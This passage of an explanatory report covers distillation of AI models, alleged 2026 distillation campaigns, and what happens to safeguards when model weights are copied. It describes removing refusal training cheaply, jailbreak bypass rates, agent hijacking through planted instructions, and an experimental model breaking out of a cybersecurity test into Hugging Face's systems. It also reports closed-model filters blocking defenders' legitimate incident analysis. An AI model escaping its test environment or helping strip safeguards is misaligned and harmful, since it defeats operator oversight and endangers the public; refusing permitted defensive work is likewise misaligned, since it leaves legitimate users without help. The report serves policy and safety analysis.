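# Distilled, ungoverned superintelligent systems: what a world of widely copied frontier capabilities would look like

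## What are distilled, ungoverned AI systems, and how could they spread?

A distilled AI system is a model that gained much of its ability by training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It becomes ungoverned when somebody runs it where no developer or authority can monitor, correct or withdraw it. At the end of 2026, a few companies hold the strongest AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Those companies can see what customers ask for and cut off a customer who wants help with an attack. Nobody can do this for a copy running on a stranger's machine. The problem is hardest for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, so most of the evidence comes from weaker ones.

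### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input (a question, a picture, a page of code) into an output. To train a model, the developer runs huge quantities of data through it and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries.

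Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights and costs far less than training it. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a small set of examples, which changes how a model behaves without the expense of repeating the original training. So the expensive step happens once, and anyone who has the resulting file can copy it for almost nothing.

A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model without holding its weights.

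People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the training-data information that the formal definition of open source asks for. The missing information matters to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model from scratch, but it matters much less for control because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, the weights are what people need to repurpose a model.

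### Two layers of safeguards

Developers guard against misuse at two levels. They build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a pathogen. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the host's computers, and include classifiers that screen requests and answers, logs that staff can search for suspicious patterns, and account bans. Developers combine these safeguards because each one sometimes fails, but attackers still get past them at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

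Anyone who obtains a model's weights also gets its refusal training, which they can fine-tune away, but they don't get the filters and logs. A company that downloads a model may build its own filters, but a user who doesn't want them can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open models as trivial to disable.

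Much of the danger also comes from what people attach to a model. Hall (2026) interviewed Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Foerster points to the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to open files, run code and act without supervision. Whoever runs a private copy chooses the harness and decides what the agent is allowed to access.

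### What "ungoverned" means

An AI system is ungoverned when its developer cannot watch how people use it, patch a flaw for every user at once, ban a user, or withdraw the model. The developer of a closed model can do all four. The power to withdraw a model was tested in June 2026. As Fortune (2026) reported, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two closed models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that affected Fable's restrictions on hacking tasks. The order could work because access to both models ran through one company. Had Anthropic published the weights, the government would have had to serve the order on thousands of people, most of them unknown.

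The developer loses the other three powers too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists what a developer can no longer do after releasing weights: gate access, monitor use or roll back the release. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms are weaker still. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

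An open-weight model can still be governed. A cloud company that hosts one behind its own filters, with logs and customer accounts, governs that copy much as the developer of a closed model would. If a criminal runs the same model on a private server, no one governs that copy. Control over closed models is also incomplete. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's guardrails through fine-tuning services, and that providers see little of what happens downstream.

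### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Open release is the simplest route, and the only one the original developer chooses. It escapes every control that operates after publication, so the remaining control is the decision to publish, which a developer can take slowly. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, for example, Z.AI let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are public, governments have little control over them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

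Distillation lets others copy much of what a model can do, even if its developer keeps the weights perfectly secure, because they can train their own model on the answers the developer sells. Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many open licences allow outsiders to do the same. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the original model's developer. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body founded by leading AI companies, warns that this can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The developer can limit such copying somewhat, because the quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the distiller collects, and the developer can monitor and close the accounts used to collect them. But detection is difficult because the same prompts have innocent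 uses.

A stolen or leaked model has all the capabilities of the original. Its developer never decided to publish it, and none of the system-level safeguards come with it. A thief also doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that keep a company careful, so security is the only barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. This is some reassurance, but a competent thief would keep a theft secret. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

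In independent rediscovery, a second developer reaches the same capability through its own research. Nothing leaks, so the first developer's security, monitoring and release decisions have no effect. The remaining controls are the laws where the second developer works and its supply of computing power. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. A rediscovered model need not be ungoverned, since its maker may keep it closed. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that his greatest fear is an authoritarian government building the world's most powerful model, and that it is irrelevant whether that government publishes the weights.

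In practice these routes combine. One company distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, a professional team removes the refusals and posts the result, and ordinary users download it. Tse and colleagues stress this last step because it means only one team needs the skill to remove safeguards, so the need for that skill protects less than it seems to.

### Why people want open weights

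Much of the case for open weights rests on being able to run a model privately, as an incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but any security team would face the same problem.

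Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. These examples are good evidence for openness in general, but the systems are modest, so they are rather weak evidence for publishing the most capable models.

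Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) focuses mainly on competition. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed the letter, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It argues that rival suppliers lower prices, and that customers who hold their own model cannot be locked in to one provider. It adds that a world relying on a few closed models has single points of failure. Many of the signers would profit from cheap models, or from selling the chips and cloud services that run them. The letter still concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that a developer cannot control a model after releasing it.

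Open weights also help safety research. Some research on how models reason internally requires direct access to the weights, which closed services don't give. With the weights, outside researchers can also check a developer's claims themselves and attack a model with the same tools a real adversary would use.

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes all open-weight models. Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never advocated a ban. The dispute is over models with dangerous capabilities and who decides which models have them.

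### Three claims that people run together

In December 2026, the strongest models work as agents for hours at a time, write and run their own code, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their abilities are still uneven and fall short of the definition of superintelligence. The best open-weight models are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at about three months on a general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates six to seven months in cyber skills. Both figures compare publicly available models, so developers' unreleased systems may be further ahead of open-weight models.

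People who warn about ungoverned AI tend to go straight from facts like these to predicting disaster. Their argument combines three claims: capabilities spread, safeguards do not spread with them, and the result is catastrophic.

There is strong evidence that capabilities spread, at least for the models of the past few years. It is unclear whether they will keep spreading at the same pace, because copying depends on access to strong teacher models and large amounts of computing power.

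Filters and account bans don't spread with a downloaded model because they belong to whoever hosts it. Refusal training does come with the file, but researchers are still studying how well it survives.

Informed people disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues, writing in July 2025, acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned against taking that as evidence of safety. The usual measure is marginal risk, meaning how much harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much marginal risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A known weakness of this measure is that each release in a series can add little enough risk to look acceptable while the total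 grows large.

Tse and colleagues go further on loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop. They leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they lack substantial evidence that open release increases it. One of the two organisations behind that judgement publishes open-weight models. The judgement is also about present systems, and Tse and colleagues promise to revise it if the evidence changes. It gives little guidance about a model far more capable than any that now exists.

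For the spread of capabilities to lead to catastrophe, other conditions must also hold. Either someone who wants to do great harm must have the computing power to run the model, and their attack must outpace whatever defenders do with similar models, or the system itself must act against the people running it when no one is in a position to shut it down. A superintelligent copy would make each of these conditions more plausible, but on the same assumptions, defenders would have access to one too.

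## How does distillation copy capabilities from one model to another?

Distillation works because a model's outputs, taken together, show how it responds to questions in general, and another model can learn from them to respond the same way. How efficiently it learns depends on what the copier can see. The owner of a model can read every probability the model computes, while a paying customer usually gets only text.

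### Learning from probabilities

Engineers first used distillation on their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to transfer what a large, slow network (the teacher) had learned to a small one (the student) that could serve many users cheaply. A trained network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. For example, a network that is almost certain a picture shows a BMW may still rate a garbage truck as much more likely than a carrot.

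The network first computes a score, called a logit, for each answer. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose the teacher processes a picture of a handwritten 2 and computes logits of 4 for "2", 2 for "3" and 0 for "7". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the two wrong answers now hold a third of the probability, up from 13%. A student that trains on the second set learns that the picture shows a 2 and that this 2 looks much more like a 3 than a 7. Another person's 2 might look more like a 7. The human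 label for either picture would be just "2", without any information about which other digits it resembles.

During training, the student processes the same picture at the same temperature, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce a number called the loss. Hinton and colleagues combined two terms:

$$L = a\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + b\,\big(-\log q^{*}\big)$$

In the first term, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student, and the term is smallest when they match. In the second, $q^{*}$ is the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at temperature 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms, and the best results generally came with $b$ considerably smaller than $a$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for higher temperatures, which weaken the first term's effect on the student roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$.

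That first term moves each of the student's logits in proportion to $q_i - p_i$, the gap between the two models' probabilities for that answer. If the student starts out giving each of the three digits a probability of one third, training on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2 pushes its logit for "7" down almost three times as hard as its logit for "3". Training on a plain label would push both down equally.

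Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, while a small one, the student, made 146 after ordinary training. When the student was trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single setting that had made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned the shape from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. So an ability can pass to a student through examples that don't visibly contain it, at least when the student has the teacher's probabilities and the task is this simple.

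### Copying from text alone

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Commercial services generally return the chosen tokens but not the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the 2015 method, so anyone copying the model has to train on the text.

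The loss then reduces to $-\log q$ for each token, where $q$ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. One token provides much less information than a full set of probabilities. But the teacher samples its tokens from those probabilities, so training on many of them moves the student toward the same probabilities. In the example above, a hundred draws at temperature 1 would give about 87 twos, 12 threes and one or two sevens. A copier can therefore make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

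The simplest procedure is to collect questions, have the teacher answer them, throw out the poor answers and fine-tune the student on the rest. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found many examples. In one, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and trained an open-weight Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

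A student model learns more from answers that come with a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers. A hard competition problem paired only with its answer, say 204, gives the student almost no guidance on how to reach that number. A trace adds hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, in steps small enough for the student to imitate, and includes the checks and abandoned attempts as well as the method that worked. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target for this reason, and companies usually hide the full trace from customers. Lambert says in a later article (*How distillation is used today*) that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens.

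A strong model can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A simple program can check arithmetic. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that only a very capable judge can decide whether a student has converted a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything. The student then learns from the teacher's scores of its work rather than by imitating the teacher's text. Lambert doubts that this matters much in practice, since model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use as graders.

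The owner of a teacher model can use a better method, on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempt and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token, so the student gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. When Alibaba compared methods for its Qwen3 models, a student scored 74.4% on a mathematics contest after on-policy distillation, against 55.0% after training on the teacher's finished texts. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used to train the year's leading models. Much of it is of this internal kind, which a customer who receives only text cannot reproduce.

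### What the student gains, and what it doesn't

Early attempts to copy capabilities through distillation had discouraging results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models had copied its confident style without its factual accuracy. On targeted tests, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

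Reasoning traces changed that. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and a set of smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the models' scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils; MATH, a broader and easier set of problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

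| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Parameters are a model's individual weights, and the table counts only those used to compute each token. R1 has 671 billion in total, so even the largest student is a much smaller file. That student kept most of the teacher's score on all three tests. The smallest student did well on MATH but poorly on the harder contest and the science questions.

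DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from R1. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one. At this size, copying a strong reasoner worked much better than learning by trial and error. But all the students began as competent models, and Qwen2.5 had already trained on a great deal of mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that traces can add reasoning with little compute to a model that already knows the subject, but not that they can supply the knowledge.

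Epoch AI's other evidence is more mixed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other tasks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

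Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that predicts a student's performance from the computing budget and how a developer divides it between teacher and student. If a developer has to train a teacher just to make one student, it usually does better to train the student directly. If the teacher already exists, distillation works better until the student's own training budget grows large. This second case applies to a company that copies a rival's model, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. Apple's experiments gave students the teacher's full probabilities, so a company that copies from text alone should expect less benefit.

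The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and that teams building open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models because training on a smaller model's outputs often works better. A laboratory that collects a rival's outputs still has to do a good deal of research before it can benefit from them.

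### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models, which it doesn't sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly via resellers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI accounted for over 3.4 million, aimed at similar skills plus data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, some of which used Claude as a grader. Moonshot and DeepSeek also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

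OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions, Just Security reported. In June Anthropic described a bigger campaign in a letter to the Senate. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had run 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

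The US government repeated the charge in more detail on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations company by company. The agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to after its break-in, was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on data obtained through distillation.

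The advisory supports the companies' claims, but it isn't fully independent of them. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Anthropic attributed the three campaigns against it using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies, and outsiders cannot easily check such records. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese state was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

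None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and Z.AI did not reply to Axios about GLM-5.2. The public replies have come from the Chinese government. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were milder in private. An American official quoted by AsiaOne said that, at meetings with American officials in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments.

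Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so any estimate of the amount of text depends on how long each exchange is assumed to be. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for long coding sessions and would put sixteen million exchanges at 160 to 400 billion tokens. The model's own output is probably smaller, because much of each coding exchange is material the customer sent in. The agencies describe billions of tokens over millions of requests, which, taken literally, suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, or about 16 billion in total.

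Even the low figure is large for fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to around 4 billion tokens. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at about 10 million tokens and the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 at about 10 billion. But a model's first round of training uses many trillions of tokens, so even 400 billion is a small addition. The alleged campaigns could have improved how an existing model reasons and writes code, but could not have built a model from scratch.

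### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies with much less computing power than their American rivals. American officials think distillation is the main reason the gap is so small. In the advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the three agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

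CNAS argues that Chinese companies, which compete in a cutthroat market, would hardly go to the trouble of distilling American models if it didn't help them. It adds that China has a relatively undeveloped industry for producing expert training data, so its developers may depend on American models to fill the gap. This is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but it can't show that distillation helps more than the companies' own research, which they also pay for.

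According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI (then called Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is weak, that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less computing. If "several" means three to five, distillation would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to between twofold and about 3.3-fold. That would close much of the gap, and developers would have to close the rest with better algorithms and engineering or lag behind.

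Lambert thinks distillation contributes less. The best models now owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing, and another company's outputs can't replace them. On this view, distillation is most useful when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data, such as research-level physics. A few thousand good examples get the student model to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can take over from there. As that later stage grows, copied text contributes less. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work similarly described distillation to Reuters as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

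The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global, but Lambert thinks the dates make it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3. Both could be nearly right if Moonshot collected the data late and used it only for small adjustments at the end of training. Outsiders can't settle the question without Moonshot's training records.

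A proper test of how much distillation contributes would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the models nor the data to do this, and that the training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, and lag on abstract puzzles. Their developers could have produced this pattern by copying the skills that are easiest to copy, or by concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

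Almost everyone who has taken a position on distillation has a stake in the debate. Anthropic sells closed models and supports tighter controls on chip exports, citing distillation as a reason. Lambert builds open models using synthetic data. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrower legal and commercial measures. Nvidia sells the chips, and Meta released an open-weight model the next month that it said used distillation throughout training.

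Distillation probably shortens the lag behind frontier models by a useful amount, and it matters most to small laboratories without much data of their own. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback for them and a smaller one for giants such as ByteDance. But a group with no training expertise and little computing power could not use Claude's answers to train a frontier model.

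Such a group might not need to if a capable laboratory publishes its student's weights. Anyone can then use that student as a teacher without an account that a company could close. They can also read all its probabilities, so they can again use the 2015 method and on-policy distillation.

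## What happens to safeguards when a model is copied?

Whether a safeguard carries over to a copied model depends on where the developer put it and whether the copy's owner wants to keep it.

| Safeguard | In downloaded weights | In a distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Request filters, logs and account bans | Absent unless the new host builds its own | Absent, though they limit what the copier can collect |
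| Trained refusals | Present but removable | Weak or absent unless the copier trains them in |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Present, and the user has reason to keep it | Depends on the student's own training |
| Knowledge left out of training | Missing until somebody adds it | Missing only if the student never learned it elsewhere |

### Protections that stay with the host

People who download Z.AI's GLM-5.3 get the model's safety training but not the protective software the company runs alongside it. In August 2026 the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company added software to screen risky requests, software to monitor the model's work, and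 training to reject malicious tasks.

Hosts that want filters can use ready-made ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes one, Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Such tools help small companies run responsible services.

The developer's safety evaluation also loses much of its value, because it covers only the exact model that was tested. After release, other people fine-tune that model, merge it with others, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, attach tools to it and upload the result for someone else to alter again. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that nobody has to evaluate these versions before people use them.

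In distillation, the teacher's filters have one lasting effect, because a copier can collect only the answers they let through. If the provider blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, the answers never enter the student's training data. But the student can still learn most of what a copier wants, such as skill in coding and careful reasoning, from answers that no filter would block. It may also already have learned the biology elsewhere, since it usually starts as a competent model.

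### Trained refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests only late in training, after it has acquired its knowledge. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge it would need to answer mostly stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can bring those abilities back.

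Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, gives a figure of about $1,200 for that model. An individual could afford even the higher figure. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the model's refusals unintentionally.

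Researchers have tried to build refusals that withstand fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo the existing protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and sometimes far fewer. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples, so several hundred steps is a short training run.

A distilled student may never learn its teacher's refusals. A copier who wants a better coding model asks the teacher for code and discards unusable answers, including refusals. The remaining answers show the student how the teacher solves problems but give it few examples of when the teacher would decline. Fine-tuning on these answers can also weaken any refusal training the student already had. A copier can add refusals afterwards, and companies that sell their models to businesses have a commercial reason to do so.

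### Tests of the GLM models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the predecessor of GLM-5.3 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, as a private user would, with the trained refusals intact and no external filters.

CAISI began with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

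By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI ran to look for refusals. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a test designed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never intended. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing".

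This is a serious gap, because attackers don't have to explain what they want an exploit for. It is also hard to close through refusal training alone, because security researchers build exploits to find out how dangerous a flaw is, and their requests look the same as attackers' requests. A model that always refused would also fail defenders, as closed models failed Hugging Face's engineers after a break-in at the company. The host of a closed model can ask who the customer is and give vetted researchers more freedom, but there is no reliable way to check who is using a downloaded model.

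CAISI also asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but many more than the American models, and it gave more detail. The graders scored whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether the answer was correct, so the result does not measure how useful GLM-5.2's answers would be to someone trying to cause harm.

The American models had their developers' system-level safeguards switched on in all these comparisons. That matches what their customers face, but it means the results can't show how much of the difference comes from Z.AI's refusal training and how much from the missing filters. CAISI also describes its results as a lower bound on how easy Z.AI's model is to misuse, because it didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

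GLM-5.2's training protected it well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in email or documents to take control of an AI agent that reads them. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI considered succeeded against the model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. This protection will probably survive copying much better than refusals do, because it serves whoever runs the model, and even a criminal doesn't want someone else to take over their agent.

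The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. These findings are probably consistent with CAISI's, because benchmark tasks of this kind usually measure ability and rarely state a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks would therefore resemble CAISI's exploit tasks more than its 30 openly malicious requests.

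*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, so its weak refusals matter more than they would in a less able model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities.

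Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and its own staff ran the tests. The finding is fairly consistent with CAISI's results on exploit tasks, but less consistent with CAISI's view that the previous GLM model was moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The safeguards may have weakened between versions, or Anthropic's techniques may have suited the model better than the public ones did. Both tests indicate that users can get help with exploits from these models.

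Attackers get past the safeguards of closed models too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch the jailbreaks they learn of, but an attacker with open weights can keep using an old version.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If the developer removes a dangerous subject from the training data, the model never learns it, and every copy of the weights lacks that knowledge too. An attacker can't uncover it with a jailbreak and has to teach it to the model instead, which ought to be much harder than removing a refusal.

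O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the open-model research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without documents on biology relevant to weapons.

The researchers needed a filter that could run on hundreds of millions of documents without much computing. They started with a list of specialist terms and approved any document that contained fewer than two of them, which covered about 91% of the collection. They then used a small language model to identify which of the remaining documents were actually about the dangerous subjects. This took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the second check and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of those in the main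 stage of training.

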